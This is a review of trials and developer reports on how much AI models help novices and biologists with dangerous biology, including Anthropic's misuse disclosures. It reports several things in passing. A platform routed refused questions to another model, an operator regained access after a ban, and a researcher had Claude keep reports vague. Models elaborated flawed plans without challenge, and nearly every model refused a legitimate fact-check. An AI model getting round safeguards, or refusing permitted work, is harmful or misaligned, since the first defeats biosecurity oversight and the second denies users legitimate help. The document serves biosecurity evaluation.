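### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

The trial's headline figure of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer. The share of questions that people got right rose by a smaller factor of about three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%.

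At 5%, the odds of a right answer are 1 to 19. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 4.16 to 19, or a chance of 4.16 ÷ 23.16, which is about 18%. The same odds ratio would mean very different things on easier tests:

| Right answers with internet only | Right answers with a model, at an odds ratio of 4.16 | Ratio of the two shares |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 |
| 20% | 51% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 81% | 1.6 |
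| 80% | 94% | 1.2 |

If we treat the 5% as exact, the confidence interval corresponds to between 12% and 27% of answers being right with a model. So the effect is clearly real, but its size is uncertain by a factor of more than two.

The fourfold figure is an average over selected tests, most of them exams, so it does not show that a novice with a model is four times as likely to succeed in making a weapon. Even with models, these novices got more than four out of five answers wrong. But the test writers picked questions that are hard for specialists, and much of what a real project requires may be easier to look up.

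Both groups were also much too sure of themselves. When participants with models said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the internet-only group. A mistake that only loses someone a mark in an exam could waste weeks in a laboratory if she doesn't notice it, which is one reason why results on paper may not carry over.

### How far to trust these trials

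What a trial measures depends on whether the model can refuse requests. A trial with safeguards on, such as RAND's, estimates how much help a member of the public could get from that model at the time. A trial with safeguards off, such as Anthropic's, estimates how much help people could get if the safeguards failed. Readers often compare the two as if they measured the same thing.

Zhang and colleagues left the models' safeguards on and reported that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming them. Their conclusion that the safeguards hardly reduced misuse seems too strong. The figure comes from software that searched participants' written responses for signs of trouble, and people who ran into a refusal may not have mentioned it. The same software detected refusals by a language model in the responses of 22% of the internet-only participants, who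 were not supposed to be using one. Many of the questions were also ordinary laboratory problems that a model has no good reason to refuse.

A legitimate researcher had the opposite experience a year later. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes asking AI agents to fact-check his review of the biosecurity literature. Nearly every model he tried refused at some point, and he went back to proofreading by hand. One anecdote can't show how strict models have become, but it is a reason not to apply the 89.6% figure to the models of late 2026.

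Scoring by rubric is biased toward long answers, which have more chances to mention something on the grader's list, and language models write long, orderly answers. OpenAI deducts points for length in its health tests for this reason. In the novice trial, answers written with a model's help were about 38 words longer and slightly less clear. Length hardly matters for the multiple-choice questions, but it could have inflated the scores of the plans in Anthropic's trial. It is a less convincing explanation for the drop in critical failures.

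Most of Zhang and colleagues' written results come from only ten people, though they criticise earlier studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants. Those ten answered many questions, which makes the averages steadier but does not make the group representative of novices in general. Some participants already had experience in testing language models or writing prompts. Most of those who did the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for right answers. This removed a reason to cheat, but perhaps also a reason to persist, which a determined attacker would have. The researchers also could not hide from participants whether they had a model, so those without one may have given up more easily.

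Developers' own tests are harder to judge, because companies often publish the score without the method. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a checklist of what such reports should disclose. The report on Gemini 2.5 Pro fully or partially met at most 5 of 19 criteria for any one test, and the report on Claude Opus 4 at most 11 of 23.

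Finally, trials with people take long enough for newer models to replace the ones tested. The novice trial appeared in February 2026 but used models from the first half of 2025, and several generations have come out since. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that models from mid-2025 frequently gave novices wrong advice and that 2026 models do better. The novice trial therefore probably underestimates how much current models help someone who can get past the safeguards. For an ordinary user, its estimate could be too low or too high, since newer models are more knowledgeable but also refuse more requests.

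## Does that help carry over to the laboratory?

In the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, language models raised novices' share of right answers from about 5% to 17%. The largest trial in a real laboratory showed no such rise. Roughly 7% of the people with only the internet completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with roughly 5% of those who also had AI. But only nine people across both groups completed it, too few to rule out a moderate benefit, and the models tested are now well over a year old.

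### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological subjects.

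The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions on five standard molecular biology tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The researchers treated the middle three as the core because they resemble stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were low-risk, and the participants never had to combine the tasks into a single project.

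The participants knew the goal of each task but received no procedure. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and pick the right supplies from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

All 153 participants took a four-hour course in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off. The internet-only group could watch videos and read papers and forums, but filters blocked chatbots and AI summaries in search results. Four people in the internet-only group later admitted occasionally using AI, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

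Hong and colleagues preregistered the trial, recording its main measure of success before it began so that they could not switch to a more favourable one afterwards. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. After the trial, the researchers lowered the pass mark for one task because the small amounts of material they had handed out made the original mark unrealistic, but they did this before learning who had been in which group.

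### Who finished

The main measure was completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Hong and colleagues tested only whether AI helped (a one-sided test) and found a P value of 0.759. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

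The AI group did somewhat better on every individual task except assembling DNA. The rounded percentages below match those in Active Site's plain-language account of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and the ratios come from the paper.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
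| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Every interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. The result for growing cells comes closest to showing a clear benefit. The AI group succeeded at it about six days sooner, typically on the third attempt rather than the fourth. Among the 128 people who came to nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. That result deserves some weight, but Hong and colleagues tested several tasks and two sets of participants without correcting for the number of tests. Running more tests makes it more likely that at least one will come out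 positive by chance.

They also split the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had more people finish at 21 of them. These results are much weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the early ones, so a lead at the start of a task tends to show up again at each later step.

The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives about an 85% chance that the true effect is positive. The researchers devised this analysis after the trial, when they saw how few people had finished, so the result is better treated as a reasonable guess than as confirmation that AI helps.

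### Why nine finishers settle so little

If two more people in the AI group had completed the core tasks, its completion rate would have been 7.8%, against 6.6% for the other group. Whether two people finish can depend on things unrelated to AI.

If AI doubled a novice's odds of finishing, the success rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12%, or from five finishers in a group of 77 to nine or ten. Chance can easily hide a difference that small. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time. They had planned for a larger rise, from 18.8% to 40.4%, but the tasks turned out to be far harder for beginners than their pilot tests had suggested.

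So the result is little evidence for or against a doubling, but it is good evidence against a very large effect. If AI had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.16, as it did the odds of a right answer in the computer-based trial, about 17 people in the AI group would have finished, rather than four.

A moderate effect could still matter for security if a great many people were trying.

### Smaller laboratory studies

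*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a much smaller trial run by Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab tried a routine three-day exercise in which bacteria take up a gene and make a harmless protein. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model. Each person could try twice.

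Three of the five people with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. After two attempts, four people with AI and three without had succeeded. A laboratory test then confirmed the protein in samples from three people with AI and two without.

With five people in each group, a statistically significant difference required at least four more successes in one group than in the other. The actual difference was one. The exercise was also too easy to be a good test of uplift, since most of the people without AI completed it and experts gave hints to anyone who got stuck. The results are consistent with uplift, as the Los Alamos researchers say, but they are equally consistent with no uplift.

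The pilot is more useful for its observations of people at work. In earlier trial runs, volunteers had used a version of ChatGPT with video and voice. Its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that had none, and many volunteers found the voice distracting and returned to text. Switching to o1 seemed to fix the button error, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. An exam would not reveal either problem. The researchers recommend that future studies record such mistakes at every stage rather than concentrate on statistical significance.

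The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has reported more worrying results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the Institute's internal studies found that novices with a language model can succeed at hard wet-lab tasks. They were also almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as people with only the internet.

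These findings conflict with Active Site's less than they seem to. Some of Active Site's novices succeeded at hard tasks without AI, so the first finding does not measure uplift without a comparison group. The second does compare two groups, but on writing a plan, a task on which other researchers have also found large gains. Hong and colleagues group the Institute's laboratory work with studies that were very small, short, or both. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the Institute itself calls knowledge alone "far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support a researcher with a doctorate can give.

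### Why computer gains shrank at the bench

A lack of tacit knowledge is the most obvious possible explanation for any shortfall in the laboratory. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues think people learn sterile technique, or how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, more easily from a demonstration than from text.

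But the results for the separate tasks don't fit this explanation well. Growing cells depends heavily on those skills, yet it is the task with the strongest evidence that AI helped. More than half of the people without AI also learned to do it. Assembling DNA involves more reading and planning, because participants had to analyse sequences and choose the right pieces, but the AI group did no better at it.

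Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that a lack of laboratory experience is a weak safeguard, since the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. The results for growing cells partly support this. But of the 95 people across the two groups who learned to grow cells, only nine also completed the other two core tasks. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, the right supplies in stock and as many attempts as they could fit into eight weeks.

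The failure at assembling DNA was partly due to wrong answers from the models, which often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI placed their first order for supplies sooner than the others, but they were no quicker to place a correct one. Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, later read the participants' conversations with the models and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Their example is a model from mid-2025 that recommended both the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way to join them.

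A novice may discover such an error, which a specialist might have caught in seconds, only when the experiment fails. Even then, she has to work out whether the advice was wrong or she followed it incorrectly.

The participants also varied widely in how they used the models. They sent an average of 23 messages a day, but some hardly used AI at all, and 40% never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of sick cells or a failed result might have been the most useful thing to show. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavy use and success at growing cells, though their estimate is too imprecise to rule one out. They suspect that skill in asking questions matters more than the number asked, and that a four-hour course was not enough to teach it.

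This difficulty doesn't show up in exams because experts write the questions. A good question about a failed experiment already includes the relevant details in the right technical terms, but a beginner in the lab may not know which details are relevant. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

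Differences between people may have mattered as much as the difference in tools. At least five people in the internet-only group both assembled DNA and produced the virus, compared with the one or two expected if success at the two tasks were unrelated, so success was concentrated among a few capable people. For growing cells, a score one standard deviation higher on a puzzle-based reasoning test was associated with nearly double the odds of success, about the same as the difference between the two groups. Average uplift among novices may therefore be a poor guide to what the most able ones could do, and a trial with nine finishers is too small to measure their uplift separately.

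### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast for completing the core tasks was 12% with only the internet and 27% with AI. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

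Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, with medians of 30% and 40%, while superforecasters gave 8% and 16%. The samples were small, and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant. The virologists expected AI to raise success by about a third, which is close to the factor of 1.42 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for a typical task. Their larger error was to greatly overestimate beginners' ability, perhaps because people who have done such work for years forget how hard it was to learn.

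Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, killing at least 100,000 people or doing a trillion dollars of damage. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems right, because the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect and tested only part of what an attacker would have to do.

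The forecasters put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of people with AI succeeded and only 5% of those without it did. They did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate in a 2026 repeat was 7%, rising to 11% by 2030.

### What newer models change

Nobody appears to have published such a repeat as of early December 2026. The September review by Chan and colleagues still relies on the 2025 trial for its evidence about novices in the laboratory.

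Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, explains the delay in an essay for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while the participants were still working. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti suggests running large trials about twice a year, alongside the quick written tests that companies run on every model. He thinks the main obstacle is finding people who can organise such trials, and that money matters less.

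His plan assumes that developers can tighten safeguards after a trial produces alarming results, so it would not work for open-weight models. He also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to develop.

Some parts of the 2025 result will become outdated sooner than others. The internet-only figure of 6.6% does not depend on any AI model, and Righetti considers it one of the trial's main contributions because researchers had disagreed widely about what novices can do unaided. The wrong advice is already partly out of date. In the example from Rodriguez and colleagues, a 2026 model recommends the right pieces of DNA and the right way to join them. If bad advice was a large part of why the AI group failed at assembling DNA, a repeat with current models could produce a noticeably higher completion rate. It is hard to say how much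 higher, since participants would still have to do the lab work themselves and ask for the right help.

Current models also have weaknesses that matter in the laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is separate from the older LAB-Bench, gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to the point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but each met only about 40% of the criteria for a good decision. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge. An experienced biologist could supply that hint but a novice usually could not, so these models may help experienced biologists much more than novices. Nobody has yet published a laboratory trial with trained biologists that could test this.

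OpenAI also introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026). It warned that charts and images chosen for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work. Using raw data should make model scores more realistic, although they still measure only the model.

Automation could make a novice's own laboratory skills less important. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two novice trials, points to a case that neither trial covers, in which a novice uses AI to design an experiment, and trained staff or robots in a commercial laboratory carry it out. Most of the difficulties that Active Site's participants had at the bench would disappear, and the large gains that other researchers found on computer-based tasks would matter much more. The novice would still need to find a laboratory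 that accepted the job.

The nearest real example is AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the instruments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, thinks such laboratories can reduce the practical skill users need. But he notes that people built and configured this one, prepared and restocked its supplies, and stepped in when equipment failed. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells, and its builders did not measure how much it would help a novice.

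## How much does AI help trained biologists?

The same AI model may be more useful to a trained biologist than to a novice, because she can ask more precise questions, recognise at least some of the bad answers, and do much of the bench work that a novice might pay a commercial laboratory to do. The evidence is mixed. In a 2026 trial, biologists with an AI model wrote significantly better laboratory plans than biologists with only the internet, but every plan contained errors that would have made it fail.

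### Experts or novices?

Some biosecurity writers would rather test how much AI models help experts than how much they help novices, because they expect experts to get dangerous help from each new model first. The main counterargument is that there are far more novices. Suppose one person in a million would kill millions of people if they could. The expected number of such people is 300 among 300 million Americans, but 0.2 among the 200,000 Americans with biology doctorates. On these figures, experts would add more to the total risk only if each were more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice. The gap could be that large because advantages multiply along the risk chain. Someone who is a little over six times as likely as a novice to pass each of four stages is about 1,500 times as likely to pass them all.

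Both arguments could be right, since one is about who gains first and the other is about who eventually adds most to the risk. It makes sense to test both groups, and to test experts early. People with a biology degree but no specialism are also worth testing, because they greatly outnumber specialists and have more of the necessary skills than complete beginners.

AI agents that can run specialised biological software may help both novices and experts. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes this as raising the "floor" for novices, who could use tools that were previously too difficult for them, and the "ceiling" for experts, who could generate and test far more designs.

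### OpenAI's 2024 trial

If AI helps experts before it helps non-experts, a trial that includes both groups should show it. At first glance, OpenAI's early trial of GPT-4 seems to do so. Participants, some with the model and some without, answered questions about five stages of making a biological weapon. Each stage involved a different agent so that nobody would learn a complete process. Expert graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

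| Participants | Gain in accuracy with GPT-4 | Gain in completeness with GPT-4 | Version of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 biologists with doctorates | 0.88 points | 0.82 points | Research version that did not refuse |
| 50 students | 0.25 points | 0.41 points | Standard version |

None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. The model did not make either group faster or more inventive. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 scored about as well as experts without it.

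The biologists' accuracy rose three and a half times as much as the students', but the comparison is unreliable because the two groups used different versions of the model, as the last column of the table shows. The students' version could refuse dangerous questions, and OpenAI noticed that students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its safeguards. A simple text search found signs of a refusal or technical error in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. The students did have one advantage, since about half of them used language models every day and very few of the experts did. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of expertise from that of using a model that refuses less often.

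The trial is also very old by this field's standards. GPT-4 could not browse the web during it, and most participants finished all five tasks in about three hours.

### Biologists with newer models

Anthropic has run more demanding trials. In one, biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or biodefence had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a difficult virus, a task that other scientists had already described in print. Graders used a 96-point rubric and checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic reports the results in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected organisations in April 2026.

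| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 attempts | 4.0 |

In the trial, biologists using a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards wrote significantly better protocols than an internet-only group of six people. A literature review from mid-2026 reports average scores of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another summary gives the score without the model as 0.27, so the relative uplift was either about 1.7 or about 2.4 times. The literature review reports an uplift of 1.97 times for the earlier trial of Opus 4.5, which had its own internet-only group of 11.

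The differences between models are harder to interpret. People with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people with the older Opus 4.5. But the Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, and each group had only about ten people, so the difference could be due to the schedule or chance. The improvement with Mythos Preview is slightly larger than that difference.

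No one produced a complete protocol. The best attempt had two critical failures, as did the best one written with Opus 4.6. Still, a specialist who can find errors has less to fix when a protocol contains fewer of them. Anthropic also says that even a perfect protocol would be difficult for experts to carry out.

Mythos Preview working alone did about as well as the average biologist using it (last row of the table). This is evidence against the idea that experts get more from a model because they can judge its answers. Perhaps a doctorate in another area of biology does not help much in spotting the mistakes that matter for a particular virus.

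Anthropic ran a separate trial in which ten biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview to plan a hypothetical biological catastrophe. The graders found no plan that was likely to succeed and to which the model had contributed a lot. They also noted that when a participant proposed an unworkable idea, the model sometimes elaborated on it without challenging the premise. They considered the results similar to those for earlier models. Anthropic reports no internet-only group for this trial, so the results can't show how much the model helped or hurt.

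### An unfamiliar danger

The planning trials mostly tested whether biologists could use published knowledge. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) tested whether a model could help biologists recognise a danger they did not already know about.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-wrote a 299-page report on mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. The report, published in December 2024, warned that such microbes could be catastrophic. Before it came out, Esvelt asked 12 people with graduate training in biology to predict what would happen if someone created and released them. Participants had an hour; ten could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the web, and two could use only the web.

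The people with AI averaged 28.5 points out of 100, and the two without it averaged 43.5. A magazine article from 2010 scored 36 on the same rubric. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and a comparison group of two was very unlikely to produce a reliable result. Esvelt himself calls the experiment a case study.

Esvelt then questioned the model himself while trying not to reveal the answers, and its summary scored 80. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored 5 under the same conditions. So the larger model could work through the problem, but the participants didn't get it to. They mostly accepted its confident early mistakes, whereas Esvelt kept asking for examples and telling it to reconsider.

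Esvelt acknowledges that he may have unintentionally given the model hints. Another weakness is that copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded all the answers, including the model's own summary. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to treat "expert" as a single category, because all the participants had studied biology but only Esvelt knew which of the model's claims to question.

Esvelt suggests using this difference as an early warning. If a model can explain a secret threat only to someone who already knows about it, its developer may still have time to add safeguards before a later model can explain it to experts who don't. People who know of such threats would have to test each new model under tight security. A new model could also gain both abilities at once, which would leave no warning.

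### What experts think of the 2026 models

Developers also ask specialists to spend time using a model and rate it. Anthropic's testers use a scale from 0 to 4. A 0 means the model offers nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches, a 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields, and a 4 means it offers rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert.

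The median rating for Mythos Preview was 2. Anthropic reports that two biology experts considered Claude Mythos 5, released in June, at least as good as a knowledgeable specialist. The median for Claude Mythos 5.1 was again 2, and the biologists who had also tested Mythos 5 rated 5.1 no higher. According to Anthropic, no expert had yet given any model a 4.

These ratings don't show much progress from one model to the next, but the scale is coarse and the panels are small. The testers also judged many of the attack scenarios they developed with the models to be largely feasible. But Anthropic says experts can work out credible scenarios without AI, so feasibility alone is not evidence that the models helped.

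Testers disagree about who benefits most. Several testers of Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, though one cautioned that people may not notice errors outside their own field. In Anthropic's chemistry results for Mythos 5, however, more expert users got more out of the model. Both could be true if novices feel the most helped while experts produce the best work. Testers of Mythos 5.1 found that it gave optimistic plans and readily revised them when challenged, and that users who did not know how to challenge it tended to carry its errors forward.

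A more structured exercise tested whether a model could make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. Each team paired a biologist with a doctorate with a person skilled in using language models, and had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. With Mythos 5, two of the three teams led by generalists beat all three teams led by plant-disease specialists, two of whom were world-leading experts. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

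Anthropic calls this result the strongest sign in any of its evaluations that Mythos 5 could help people develop new biological weapons. But if the six teams had been equally good, there would still have been a one-in-five chance of generalists taking the top two places. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the two specialist teams did slightly better on average than the three generalist teams, though the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists spotted small technical problems that the model had missed.

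The speed-up is even less certain, since 72.5 days is the graders' estimate, not the time a comparison group took. All the teams had AI, so the exercise also can't show how large the gap between generalists and specialists would have been without it. Seven of the nine participants in the repeat thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but they had not tried doing it that way.

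OpenAI has published less about experts using its recent models. SecureBio's biologists used a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, and SecureBio concluded that it gave "meaningful expert uplift" on dual-use tasks but still needed human judgement. OpenAI adds in the model's system card that SecureBio saw potential for substantial uplift among laboratory experts with little computing experience. These experts are an example of specialists who lack one piece of a project. SecureBio's findings are informed opinion, and it did not compare biologists with and without the model.

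OpenAI compares GPT-6 Astra's scores with those of experts but reports no new trial of biologists using the model. Astra scored below the warning level on all four tests of whether it might help an expert design something new and dangerous. The tests use harmless tasks as stand-ins. In one, the model predicts how small changes affect a well-studied human protein, and Astra scored 0.40 against a provisional warning level of 0.60. It did better at rebuilding biological AI tools from the papers that described them. On six of these tasks, a version of Astra without safeguards recovered 83% of the original tools' performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That ability might be valuable to a laboratory biologist who cannot program.

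In *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, MCNAIR urges Anthropic to expand its evaluations with human participants and to arrange independent risk assessments. Larger groups would help most, because with a dozen or fewer biologists per group, even a substantial change from one model to the next is hard to distinguish from chance.

### Experts in the laboratory

The clearest published example of AI improving experts' laboratory work comes from harmless research. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, that used GPT-5 to try to improve cloning, a routine technique in which biologists join pieces of DNA and put the joined DNA into bacteria, which copy it. The model proposed changes, scientists carried them out and uploaded the results, and the model used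 these to propose further changes. The scientists gave it no scientific guidance beyond the data.

The best combination produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA. Most of the gain came from a simple change in handling, which improved one step 36-fold. A more original idea improved another step 2.6-fold. The scientists repeated the best experiments to confirm them, which mattered because many promising first-round results shrank when retested.

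A 79-fold gain in the efficiency of one technique does not make a biologist 79 times as productive. Many projects don't need more copies, and OpenAI does not expect the more original method to replace the standard one for most uses. The experiment also compared two protocols rather than two groups of people, and scientists might have found some of the same improvements if they had spent as many rounds looking. Still, the project shows that a model can learn from real experiments when competent people carry them out. The novices in Active Site's trial often could not carry out experiments competently.

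Red Queen Bio also worked with a robotics company to build a robot that could follow written cloning instructions. With one of the improved protocols, the robot's relative gain was 89% of what people achieved, but it produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did.

The mid-2026 literature review found 11 uplift trials, none of which tested trained biologists in a wet lab. As of early December 2026, no such trial appears to have come out since.

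Experts are difficult to study in small trials that compare groups because they differ so much. A recent graduate and a professor with 20 years of virology experience might both count as experts, and a small trial could easily put more of the strongest people in one group. One proposed solution is a crossover trial, in which each expert does one task with AI and a similar task without it. Half use AI on the first task and half on the second, so that practice does not favour either condition.

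A crossover trial, in which each person does one task with AI and another without it, could need far fewer participants than a trial with two separate groups. Suppose AI saves experts an average of 5 hours on a laboratory task, and their completion times have a standard deviation of 15 hours. A trial with two separate groups would need nearly 300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the saving. A crossover trial would need about 35 if the difference between each person's two times had a standard deviation of 10 hours. However, the two tasks would have to be equally difficult, and people who used AI first would still know anything useful they had learned from it when they did the second task.

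## What attempted misuse have developers reported?

Trials can show what people achieve with a model when researchers ask them to try, but not who is trying to misuse models in the real world. AI companies can see some of these attempts in conversations with the models they host. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) describes misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases concerning biology and six concerning conventional weapons. Anthropic knows of no earlier case in which a private company publicly shared evidence that people might be using its platform to develop biological weapons.

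The users in the biology cases were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. It withheld their institutions and countries, partly because identifying the scientists could endanger them.

### Five cases from biology

Anthropic reports that in May 2026 its classifier blocked every exchange connected with a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to do gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Such research gives an organism new or stronger properties. But the research continued, and Claude later helped edit documents about it.

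In the second case, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's safeguards kept this work on its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. The company estimates that the uplift was limited and mainly clerical. "Clerical" seems to understate the help, which included designing studies and interpreting results, but these older models are much less capable at biology than Anthropic's best ones.

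In the third case, someone used the far more capable Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. It was for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. The model wrote the central hypothesis and the experimental design as well as the text. The classifier did not block the work, which was explicitly about weakening the virus.

The last two cases involved toxins that can't spread from person to person. One researcher, with state support, used Claude to build an atlas of venom components and software for designing new ones. The stated goal was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the software could also design harmful compounds. Another researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research programme, mostly with stated medical aims, and told Claude to keep some descriptions in progress reports vague. The classifier allowed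 most of the work in both cases.

Anthropic says this was by design, because the classifier is meant to keep novices from getting information about known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. These users were trained scientists working on new compounds. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can reliably detect intent in such technical work, and that the company should offer its models' strongest biological capabilities only through trusted access.

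Anthropic explicitly estimates uplift only for the bird flu case, and that estimate is a judgement from reading the conversations. Uplift from the one-hour grant application is harder to assess, because nobody knows how good the application was or what the same person would have written without help. The model may have saved weeks of writing, but an application comes before the laboratory work.

### The 30-day review

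Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions". It found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential.

In *Anthropic report*, an article for her health newsletter, Gounder (2026) points out that Anthropic did not say how many efforts were in the second group. If "most" means more than half, the number is at most about 17, and it could be far smaller. Some press coverage left out this distinction. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, a CNN story, McPhillips describes all 35 as involving potentially concerning activity. The story also quotes Anthropic's remark that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, which comes from the chapter on hacking and is not about biology.

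The figure of 35 is not a rate of misuse either. The review covered only activity that Anthropic had connected with these institutions, so it would have missed anyone who hid the connection well. Readers also can't compare the figure with the amount of similar research by scientists in the United States or Europe, because Anthropic has published no matching review of them.

Anthropic considers the cases evidence of significant dual-use research linked to states of concern, "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". It says the people involved routinely get around its restrictions and often know that their work is dual-use.

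The first part of this reading is reasonable, because the bird flu plan was at a very early stage, the orthopoxvirus case was a funding application, and none of the five accounts describes a finished weapon or a stated wish to build one. But the evidence covers only what people did with Claude. In the chikungunya case, scientists used Claude through a platform whose developers had set it up to send questions Claude would refuse to another company's model. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not name this model or say whether it answered. The platform's operator also regained access to Claude within days of the ban. A scientist who got little help from Claude may therefore have got more elsewhere.

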